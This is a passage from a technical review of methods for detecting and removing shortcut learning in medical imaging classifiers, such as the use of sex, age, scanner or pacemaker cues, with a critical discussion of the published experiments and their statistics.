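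This is better evidence that the classifier uses sex than a high probe score would be, because changing the link between sex and diagnosis changed the classifier's performance. It shows that networks can learn this shortcut when sex strongly predicts diagnosis in the training data, but not that an ordinary ADNI classifier relies on sex, especially if its developers matched the groups by sex, as Tinauer and colleagues did.

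To locate the shortcut in the brain, Achara and colleagues ranked atlas regions by their importance in heatmaps from three networks: the biased Alzheimer's classifier, the unbiased one, and the network that predicted sex or race. They subtracted the unbiased ranking from each of the other two and correlated the differences. The correlations for one network design were 0.85 and 0.59 on the two sex-biased data sets and 0.32 on the race-biased one. The correlations for the other design were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.08, in the same order.

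Subtracting the same ranking from both sides is enough to create a correlation. If the three rankings were equally similar, the expected value would be about 0.5, so 0.59 is unremarkable. The researchers used a permutation test to account for this. The test confirmed the result with both designs for the first sex-biased data set, but with neither design for the second. For race, it was significant only for the design with a correlation of 0.08, which is hard to interpret. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, the group's follow-up paper, extends the method to chest X-rays and photographs and describes its evidence as correlational.

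### Varying how much a classifier encodes

If a classifier uses age as a shortcut, changing how much age information its features contain should change its mistakes. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a test in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*. Their main example was a network that detects pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays.

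They first used an ordinary probe to predict patients' ages from the effusion classifier's frozen features. Its average error was 11.9 years, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age for everyone and 6.4 years for a network trained directly on age. The classifier therefore encoded some age information, but far less than the X-rays contained.

The researchers then added a second head that predicts age from the same features. Training calculates a gradient from each head's loss, which determines how to adjust the encoder's weights. Brown and colleagues multiplied the age gradient by a factor s before it reached the encoder:

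encoder gradient = disease gradient + s × age gradient

When s is positive, the encoder learns to keep more information about age. When s is 0, the age head has no effect on the encoder, so the model is an ordinary disease classifier. A negative s reverses the age gradient, so the encoder learns to make age harder to predict while the age head still learns to predict it as well as possible.

They trained five networks with different random seeds for each of 25 values of s between −0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 125 networks. They then froze each network and trained a new linear probe to measure how much age information remained. A larger error in years means less age information.

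They also needed a measure of how the classifier's mistakes vary with age. Among people who have an effusion, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts from age whether the classifier detects it. They fitted another among people without an effusion, to predict false alarms. If b₁ and b₀ are the two coefficients for age, then

separation = (|b₁| + |b₀|) / 2

A separation of 0 means neither kind of mistake becomes more or less common with age. At 0.01, the odds of a positive result change by about 10.5% per decade of age, and at 0.02 by about 22%.

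Some of this variation could have a medical cause, since age affects both the risk of disease and its appearance. Brown and colleagues therefore count the use of age as a shortcut only if it makes performance less equal across ages without considerably improving performance. To test this across the 125 networks, they exclude those with an AUC below 0.8 and calculate the rank correlation between the probe's error and the separation. A negative correlation means that networks with more age information tend to be less fair.

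To check the test, they made two more training sets by randomly dropping X-rays, with a probability that depended on age and diagnosis. One set had a larger age difference between people with and without an effusion, and the other had none. The AUCs and separations below are for ordinary classifiers without an age head.

| Training data | Age difference | AUC | Separation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
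| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | 0.011 | −0.224 |
| Biased by design | 11.2 years | 0.901 | 0.040 | −0.668 |
| Balanced | 0.1 years | 0.883 | 0.002 | 0.116 (not significant) |

The results match what a shortcut would produce. The correlation was strong where age predicted the diagnosis well, weak where age predicted it slightly, and not significant where the groups had nearly the same average age. The classifiers trained on the biased data also had the highest AUC on test data with the same bias, but they did worse on the other two test sets.

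The most useful comparison is between networks that encode age about equally well. Among those with a probe error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the average separation was 0.0016 on the balanced data and 0.0384 on the biased data. The odds of a positive result changed by 1.6% per decade of age on the balanced data and by 47% on the biased data. Someone with only the probe results would have judged these networks equally likely to rely on age.

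The correlation of −0.224 on the original data is statistically significant but weak. Reversing the age gradient on those data improved fairness slightly but also lowered the AUC. Some of the apparent fairness gain may come from networks whose predictions had become less related to everything, including age.

Results on the original data differed for other labels. For atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), age encoding and fairness were not significantly related. For the label "abnormal", networks that encoded age better tended to be fairer, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the ordinary classifier may have used age too little. Training an encoder to discard age could have made that classifier worse.

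They also tested for race information in a classifier that detects an enlarged heart. This condition was more common among the Black patients in the data (19.8%) than among the White patients (11.5%). The correlation between race information and unfairness was 0.469. It is positive because they measured race information by the probe's AUC, which rises as the information increases. Here, some of the networks were fairer than the ordinary classifier and just as accurate.

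### Unfairness without a detected shortcut

A skin-disease classifier showed all the warning signs of an age shortcut. In its training data, people with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than people with other conditions. A probe predicted age from the classifier's features with an error of 9.58 years, compared with 13.29 for guessing the average age and 7.32 for a network trained to predict age. The classifier also missed acne more often in older people. Its separation, which measures this effect of age, was between 0.058 and 0.076. At the top of that range, the odds of a positive result fall by 53% per decade of age.

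Varying the age information had no clear effect on fairness (correlation −0.177, p = 0.07). Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut was probably not the main cause of the unfairness. Other possible causes are that acne looks different in older people, that the training data contain too few examples of it in that group, or that doctors label it less reliably at that age.

The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that counted as a shortcut in the X-rays. Only the X-ray result was statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two classifiers behave differently. The acne result is better read as a failure to detect a shortcut than as evidence that there was none.

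Differences in error rates can also come from the test set. In one of Glocker and colleagues' experiments, a network that identifies X-rays with no sign of disease wrongly classified 23% of the Black patients who had a finding as disease-free, against a target of 20%. After the researchers resampled the test set so that the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease, the figure fell to 20%. For pleural effusion, part of the difference between the groups remained. Resampling takes much less computation than training 125 networks, so it makes sense to try it first.

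Simulations support the test when a shortcut is either strong or absent. Brown and colleagues added small red or green squares to pictures of handwritten digits and trained networks to classify each digit as below 5 or not. When color was almost unrelated to the answer, the test gave a false alarm in 3 of 50 data sets, about the expected 5%. When color was closely related to the answer, the test detected the shortcut in all 50.

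On real data, the method requires the suspected attribute to be recorded for every patient, so it can't reveal a shortcut nobody has thought of. Each combination of attribute and diagnosis requires a new set of networks. The added head must also vary how much information about the attribute the networks encode, so that the error in predicting it ranges from close to that of a network trained directly on the attribute to close to that of a blind guess. If the range is narrow, or if some groups are too small to measure error rates reliably, the correlation may be misleading. The correlation also doesn't measure how strong the shortcut is.

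The correlation describes a training recipe, meaning a network design, a data set and a training method. A hospital that has bought a finished classifier has only one network and usually can't retrain it. A clear correlation for the vendor's recipe is a good reason to distrust the product, but the hospital's network could rely on age more or less than others trained the same way.

Brown and colleagues tested age and race, but the same design could test for a scanner shortcut. In the 1,000-scan example, the rule "scanner A means Alzheimer's" misdiagnoses all 50 healthy people scanned on A and none of the 450 scanned on B. It detects every patient scanned on A and misses all 50 scanned on B. A rule based on hippocampal volume would have similar error rates on both scanners, so the scanner rule's uneven error rates would reveal the shortcut.

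Reversing the gradient would be harder in this example. A probe could correctly predict the scanner for 74% of the scans from hippocampal volume alone, so an encoder that removed information about the scanner would also have to discard much of the anatomy. Balancing the data first avoids this conflict. In the effusion experiment, balancing reduced the separation from 0.011 to 0.002 without lowering the AUC. But here it would leave only 200 scans, because there are just 50 patients on scanner B and 50 healthy people on scanner A.

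### Recent work on encoding and use

*SHORTKIT-ML* combines probes with other detectors, on the reasoning that agreement between methods is more reliable than any single method. In tests on artificial features with no shortcut, 3 of its 12 detectors raised a false alarm every time. Requiring at least seven detectors to agree removed the false alarms. On chest X-rays from CheXpert, 6 to 8 of 13 detectors flagged sex as a shortcut, or 3 to 5 of 10 when the three unreliable ones are excluded. But the toolkit defines a shortcut as information about an attribute that remains in the features once the diagnosis is known, so a classifier would still have a shortcut even if its head ignored that information.

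*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a model's features encode a patient attribute separately from how much detecting a finding depends on that attribute. The study used 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients at one hospital, six pretrained encoders, 24 patient attributes and 10 findings, such as fluid in the lungs. For each attribute, the researchers fitted a linear regression that predicts the features from the attribute, then subtracted the prediction from the features. They then retrained a linear head to detect the finding and recorded the drop in AUC.

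| Attribute | AUC of a probe for it | Average AUC lost by removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to predict and had almost no effect on the findings. Heart failure had the largest effect, although it was harder to predict. This effect is not a sign of a shortcut, because heart failure causes fluid and an enlarged heart that are visible on the X-ray. The strength of the association between an attribute and a finding in the hospital's records explained about half the variation in lost AUC. Adding the probe's score explained less than another 1% of the variation.

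Despite the small loss for race, the detectors did not work equally well for everyone. Their AUC differed by an average of 0.069 between the racial groups with the highest and lowest scores. In the six main encoders, removing race from the features reduced this gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to differences in how common the findings are and how they appear in each group, along with chance variation in the smaller groups.

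Their method has two weaknesses as a test of whether a detector uses an attribute. First, it removes only what a linear model can predict. A small nonlinear network could still recover sex and race from the altered features, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91. Kim and colleagues therefore claim only to measure linear use, although a nonlinear removal method ranked the five attributes they tried in the same order. Second, they retrained the head after each removal. A head that had relied on the scanner could switch to another clue to the hospital and lose little accuracy. A small loss therefore shows that the detector can do without the attribute, but the original head may still have used it.

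## Changing the suspected cue and watching the decision

To find out whether a classifier uses a suspected cue, researchers have to change the cue without changing the classifier and see whether the diagnosis changes. If the cue comes from the scanner, they can scan the same people on two machines, but this is expensive, and it doesn't help when the cue is a pacemaker or a second disease. Researchers therefore edit the images or the features.

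### Adding a disease to a normal X-ray

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that adds a disease to a real chest X-ray. The user supplies the X-ray and a short text prompt, such as "left upper lobe mass". The program adds noise to the image, and a diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt. The more noise the program adds, the more the result can differ from the original. The researchers combined two existing models without further training, one that generates chest X-rays from text and one that edits ordinary pictures.

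The researchers checked the edits before using them to test classifiers. They added each of eight findings separately to 100 X-rays that showed no disease, which gave 800 edited images. Two readers who did not know the prompts judged 400 images each. They considered 93% of the images realistic. For six of the findings, the requested disease was visible in 89% to 99% of the images. The figures were lower for emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%), so the researchers dropped those two.

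It was harder to make sure that nothing else had changed. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images meant to show edema (fluid in the lung tissue), which is medically plausible because heart failure often causes both. But they also saw one in 35% to 50% of the images for every other finding. The readers never judged unedited X-rays, so we can't know how often they would have called a real image artificial or a normal heart enlarged.

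Cooke and colleagues then tested four published classifiers, each of which scores many findings at once. They gave each classifier normal X-rays and six edited versions of each X-ray. They converted every score to a percentile of that classifier's scores for the whole collection and recorded the median change. If each score responded only to its own finding, adding a lung mass would raise the score for a mass without changing the score for a hernia.

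In all four classifiers, adding one finding changed the scores for others. Adding a different finding raised the pneumonia and edema scores of ElixrB, a large pretrained model, by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another large pretrained model, was the least affected overall, but adding a mass still raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points. The researchers conclude that the classifiers probably use one disease as a shortcut for another.

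The edits could explain part of this result. If an enlarged heart appears in a third or more of the images meant to show only a mass, a higher score for an enlarged heart is partly correct. Both large pretrained models also tended to report edema regardless of what the researchers had added. This could be a shortcut or a response to a faint haze that the editor leaves in every image.

A large rise in percentile need not change a diagnosis either. In the collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), only 191 of 64,628 X-rays (0.3%) show a hernia. A score could rise from the 20th percentile to the 78th and still be far below any sensible threshold for reporting a hernia.

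A sham edit helps to separate the effect of the cue from the effect of the editing. The researcher runs the same editor at the same strength, but with a prompt that asks for no change in the cue, and then calculates

effect of the cue = average output after the real edit − average output after the sham edit

Suppose a classifier gives an average disease probability of 0.10 to the original scans, 0.25 to the sham edits and 0.40 to the real edits. The effect of the cue is the difference between the real and sham edits, which is 0.15. Comparing the real edits with the originals would give 0.30 instead. Cooke and colleagues compared their edits only with the untouched originals.

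They also trained a classifier on a mixture of real NIH X-rays and synthetic ones. Its AUC for edema was 0.96 on other NIH X-rays, compared with 0.77 for a published classifier trained only on real NIH images. At Stanford, the AUCs were 0.77 and 0.72. The researchers attribute the improvement to weaker shortcuts. But the largest gains on the NIH images were for edema and hernia, the two rarest findings, with 268 and 191 real examples. Thousands of extra examples of a rare disease could improve a classifier even if it had never used a shortcut.

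### How large a shift means a shortcut

A shift in the output is hard to interpret without knowing how large it would be for a classifier that doesn't use the cue. Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, measured this by training classifiers while controlling how well a shortcut predicted the label in the training data.

The researchers' image editor adds or removes one object, such as a pacemaker or a chest drain. A separate classifier that recognizes the object guides each denoising step, a penalty keeps the result close to the original, and a mask confines the change to a small area. For each disease, the researchers made three training sets, in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the diseased images contained the object. In the 50% set, the object was unrelated to the disease. They trained a classifier on each set, then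 edited a balanced set of test images, removing the object where it was present and adding it where it was absent.

| Disease and object | Diseased training images with the object | AUC, same mix as training | AUC, balanced test | Average size of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart, pacemaker | 100% | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| | 75% | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| | 50% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
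| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 100% | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| | 75% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| | 50% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 |

For both diseases, the shift grew with the strength of the correlation, which is good evidence that the method responds to reliance on the object. But the output moved by 0.12 even in the classifier for which pacemakers were not a useful cue. An auditor who found a shift of 0.12 in a hospital's classifier could easily mistake it for evidence of a shortcut.

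Keeping the sign of each shift in the classifier's output helps because random errors then cancel out in the average. Removing a pacemaker lowered the output by 0.40 on average in the most biased classifier and raised it by 0.01 in the unbiased one.

Each object also needs its own scale for judging the shift. When the classifier could rely completely on chest drains, the shift was 0.13, about the same as for pacemakers when they were useless as a cue. Incomplete edits are a likely reason, since a strong shortcut can look harmless if the editor leaves most of the cue in place. The editing changed the object-recognizing classifier's confidence by 0.76 on average for pacemakers but by only 0.22 for drains. In the most biased classifier, adding a drain raised the output by 0.22, while removing one lowered it by only 0.04.

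The editor may also have learned the same correlation as the classifier. If pacemakers usually appear alongside enlarged hearts in its training images, it may shrink the heart when it removes the pacemaker. A classifier that measures the heart correctly would then change its output and appear to depend on pacemakers. To reduce this risk, Weng and colleagues trained the object-recognizing classifier only on diseased images and used the mask to keep the edits small.

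A mask can't protect the anatomy when the cue is a scanner effect that covers the whole image. The researcher can instead run a separate segmentation program on the image before and after the edit to check that anatomical measurements, such as the volume of the hippocampus, have stayed the same.

### Changing the features instead of the image

Researchers can avoid generating images altogether by editing the representation. The simplest edit removes one direction. Let z be the features of a scan and u a direction of length 1 along which scans from two scanners differ. The edited features are

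z′ = z − (z · u)u

If the head is linear with weights w, the edit lowers its score by (w · u)(z · u). When w · u is zero, as in the invented head that used only atrophy, the edit doesn't change the output, even if a probe can accurately predict the scanner from the features.

Finding u is difficult. If most of the Alzheimer's scans come from one scanner, the average difference between the two scanners' features includes brain shrinkage, so removing that difference would also remove information about the disease. Calculating the difference separately for patients and healthy people avoids this.

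A classifier may also encode the cue in several directions. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, removing the direction that encoded a person's sex did not affect the performance of heavily biased classifiers, even though they did very badly on groups that broke the pattern in the training data. If removing one direction changes nothing, that is therefore only weak evidence that the classifier ignores the cue.

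A sparse autoencoder can find several cue-related features at once. It reconstructs the classifier's features rather than the image, and its code is longer than its input. A penalty keeps most numbers in the code close to zero, which encourages each one to represent a single property. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, April 2026) applied this method to photographs of skin lesions. A colored bandage was visible beside half of the benign lesions in the data but only 0.5% of the malignant ones, so a network could learn that a bandage means "benign".

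The researchers fitted a sparse autoencoder to a trained classifier's features. Using a small set of labeled images, they measured how strongly each number in the code correlated with the presence of a bandage. They set the top 1% to zero, decoded the result and passed it to the classifier's unchanged head.

With 25 labeled images from each combination of diagnosis and bandage status, deleting the numbers raised a ResNet50 network's accuracy on malignant lesions with bandages from 33.5% to 74.9%, and its average accuracy over the four groups from 71.6% to 83.0%. Because the head stayed the same, this is good evidence that the head had been using information in the deleted numbers. The four groups in the labeled set were the same size, so a number that represented only malignancy would not have correlated with bandages.

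The method worked less well on an older network, AlexNet, where accuracy on the same group rose from 38.6% to 52.8%. With 200 labeled images per group, the method reached 58.9%, while retraining the head reached 66.1%. The cue may be harder to isolate in AlexNet's features.

Accuracy also stayed roughly level until the researchers deleted more than 70% of the code, so the exact choice of numbers may matter little. Deleting a random 1% would be a useful control, but Ahsan and colleagues don't report one.

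### Comparing heatmaps

The OSCAR method, from December 2025, extends Achara and colleagues' comparison of heatmap rankings. It uses the same three kinds of network: the classifier under test, a disease classifier trained on balanced data, and a network that predicts sex. For each network, it ranks the regions of every image by average heat, then takes each region's median rank across the test images. The score is the partial correlation between the tested classifier's ranking and the sex predictor's ranking, controlling for the balanced classifier's ranking.

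*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* tested the method on deliberately biased classifiers. One learned to detect fluid around the lungs from X-rays of 4,975 women with the condition and 4,975 men without it, but only 25 men with it and 25 women without it. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the network and how the method divided the image. A similarly biased Alzheimer's classifier trained on brain MRI had a partial correlation of 0.89.

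Three rankings that were all equally similar to one another would give a partial correlation of at most 0.5, so general similarity between the heatmaps can't explain these values. The reported p-values are less convincing because they come from shuffling the regions as if they were independent, whereas heatmaps of this kind are coarse and neighboring regions tend to have similar values.

The score also changed with the strength of the shortcut. As the researchers added X-rays that broke the link between sex and disease, the partial correlation fell toward zero. The AUC of a probe for sex fell only slightly, from 0.924 on the features of the most biased ResNet50 classifier to 0.909 on those of the balanced one.

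The heatmaps were less useful for locating the cue. In a network that predicted hair color from photographs of faces, the researchers used the maps to reduce the weight of suspicious regions, and worst-group accuracy rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. On chest X-rays, the same step raised worst-group accuracy from 25.9% to 30.3% in one network and lowered it from 34.6% to 33.4% in another. The paper suggests that no fixed set of regions separates the signs of sex from the signs of fluid, because signs of sex are spread across much of a chest X-ray and signs of fluid vary in position.

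If a scanner changes the contrast of the whole brain, a classifier could read that contrast from the hippocampus, and its heatmap would then highlight the region that a doctor would want it to use. A heatmap can also highlight areas outside the disease when the classifier is using the disease. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Classification*, studied a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and collects information from them in a single summary. The network classified breast ultrasound images reliably, but the patches whose features most resembled the summary were often outside the tumor.

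Bai and colleagues attribute this to reliance on the background. But patches exchange information at every layer of a transformer, so a background patch may contain information from the tumor. Blurring the background and running the classifier again would be a more direct test.

### Separating disease from confounder during training

Müller and Berens compared ways to stop a network from learning a known shortcut in the first place. Their encoder reduces each image to four numbers. Two go to a head that predicts the disease and two to a head that predicts the confounder. Training minimizes

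classification loss + λ × dependence between the two pairs

The study tested three measures of dependence. Distance correlation is zero only if the two pairs are independent. Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) trains a small extra network to estimate how much information the pairs share. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how much two distributions differ. The study also tested adversarial training and rebalancing. Adversarial training reverses the confounder's gradient, much as Brown and colleagues did for age. Rebalancing repeats images of the rare combinations until the confounder no longer predicts the disease.

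One task was to detect fluid around the lungs, with sex as the confounder. The other was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, with an artificial filter applied to the image as the confounder. In both training sets, the confounder matched the diagnosis in 95% of the images. The table shows the AUC for detecting the disease in test images where the confounder was unrelated to the diagnosis ("balanced") and where the pattern was the opposite of the one in training ("reversed").

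| Training method | Chest, balanced | Chest, reversed | Retina, balanced | Retina, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| MINE | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
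| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| MMD and rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The two methods that performed well in both tasks were MINE and distance correlation combined with rebalancing. The combination took 3 minutes to train on the chest X-rays, while MINE took 52. On those X-rays, rebalancing alone did almost as well as either method.

The ordinary chest classifier had learned more than the shortcut and appears to have combined signs of sex with signs of disease. Its AUC was 0.79 on the balanced images and 0.46 on the reversed ones, whereas a classifier that ranked X-rays purely by sex would have AUCs of 0.5 and about 0.05, respectively.

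MMD may have performed poorly because minimizing it doesn't make the disease numbers independent of the confounder numbers. MMD is zero whenever two sets of numbers have the same distribution, even if one is an exact copy of the other. With MMD and rebalancing on the retinal images, a simple classifier could still detect the filter from the disease numbers with 96% accuracy.

Information about the confounder did not always do much harm. After rebalancing, the disease numbers still predicted a person's sex with 67% accuracy, compared with 54% when the researchers added distance correlation, but the AUCs on the reversed chest X-rays were nearly the same, at 0.84 and 0.85.

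These methods require a label for the confounder. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) describes a method that reduces the need for labels. They adapt a teacher network to a small set of images selected to exclude the shortcut, then train a student network on the large biased set while penalizing differences between the two networks' predictions at several layers. In many of their experiments, the student did about as well as a network trained on unbiased data. Selecting the teacher's images still requires enough knowledge of the shortcut to exclude it.

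The reversed test set can audit a finished classifier, which none of these training methods can do. It consists of real images, so it has no editing artifacts. The main obstacle is finding enough images of the rare combinations. Only 100 of the 1,000 scans in the earlier example break the pattern, and they can't serve as new test images if the network was trained on all 1,000.

### Planting a shortcut to test the check

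Weng and colleagues learned what their editor's results meant by applying the editor to classifiers with known biases. Any check for shortcuts can be tested this way. The researcher trains some classifiers on data where a planted cue is correlated with the diagnosis and others on data where it is not, then uses a reversed or balanced test set to confirm which classifiers use the cue. The researcher then runs the check on all of them and counts how often it correctly identifies whether a classifier uses the cue.

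*SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) provides real breast MRI data for this purpose. The task is to tell slices with a tumor from slices without one. The researchers examined more than 100 recorded properties of the patients and scans. For each property that was common enough, they chose training and validation images so that all the tumor slices had one value of the property and all the tumor-free slices had another. The test set, which came from other patients, did not have this pattern. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50.

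| What separated the two groups | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random selection, 400 patients) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Scanner field strength | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| Upside-down images | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Menopause | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Type of surgery | 0.70 | 0.74 |

When the correlation was perfect, a network depended completely on field strength or image orientation, but much less on ethnicity, menopause or surgery, which are presumably harder to detect in a slice. The results for field strength and orientation were about the same in ten repetitions with different patients.

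Field strength is a particularly useful cue to plant when testing whether a method can detect shortcuts in brain MRI classifiers, because it affects the whole image and, according to Won and colleagues, people can't see the difference. A heatmap method that can detect a small mark in one corner might still miss a difference in field strength. The planted cue should therefore resemble the suspected one, and the test should cover several strengths of correlation between the cue and the label, since real correlations are rarely perfect.

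Boland, Goatman and colleagues (2024), in *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going*, used planted cues to test whether prediction depth can reveal a shortcut. Prediction depth is the number of layers a network needs before its answer stops changing, and an easy cue should let the network settle on an answer earlier. According to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), the researchers added small red squares or faint curved lines to every training image of one class, then trained one network on the altered set and another on clean images. They compared the average prediction depth of the two networks on test images where the cue was equally common in both classes.

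Boland and colleagues report that their method, which also compares the distributions of the networks' outputs, could identify the layers where a shortcut appeared. The visual complexity of a cue was related both to how deep in the network it appeared and to how heavily the network relied on it. According to the survey, the researchers tested only artificial cues, and the method needs a data set without the shortcut for comparison. A hospital that suspects its classifier relies on the scanner as a cue usually has no such data set.

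None of these studies tested reconstruction error this way. One could do so with the breast MRI data by training 20 classifiers with the field-strength cue and 20 without it, then fitting the same kind of post-hoc decoder to each. If 18 of the classifiers trained without the cue and 17 of those trained with it had a low reconstruction error, a low error would multiply the odds that a classifier was trained without the cue by only 18/17, or about 1.06. If only 2 of those trained with the cue had a low error, it would multiply the odds by 9. The OSCAR experiments give a reason to expect a figure closer to 1.06, because the sex probe's score hardly differed between biased and balanced chest classifiers.

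### What a test at another hospital can reveal

An external test can reveal a shortcut only if the cue relates to the diagnosis differently at the new hospital, so a good result can be misleading. In the retinal experiment by Müller and Berens, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.99 on the original test images, none of which had the artificial filter. When the link between filter and disease was reversed, its AUC was 0.74.

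If the cue is absent from every image, it can't change their ranking much, so the AUC may stay high. A hospital with only one scanner could also get a high AUC, then see performance fall after it bought a second scanner and used it mainly for memory patients. Accuracy at a fixed threshold may reveal a problem that doesn't affect AUC, because a cue shared by every image can push all the scores up or down together.

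A poor result doesn't identify its cause. Weng and colleagues note that if pacemakers often appear together with text markers on X-rays, a fall in AUC can't show which one the classifier was using. AUC may also fall at a new hospital because its patients are at an earlier stage of disease or its doctors apply the diagnosis differently.

Researchers can first compare errors across scanners or other recorded properties within the new hospital, then edit the scans to change the most suspicious one. Suppose an Alzheimer's classifier trained on scans from scanners A and B does badly at a hospital with scanner C, and editing the new scans to look like those from scanner A improves its accuracy. The classifier may have used the scanner as a shortcut, or the unfamiliar contrast may just have made the scans harder to classify.

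A better comparison uses two edited copies of each new scan, one that looks like it came from scanner A and one that looks like it came from scanner B. The classifier was trained on both kinds of image, so unfamiliar contrast can't easily explain a difference in its diagnoses. If it diagnoses Alzheimer's more often in the scanner A copies, and the edits have left the anatomy unchanged, it is using the scanner's appearance as a cue.
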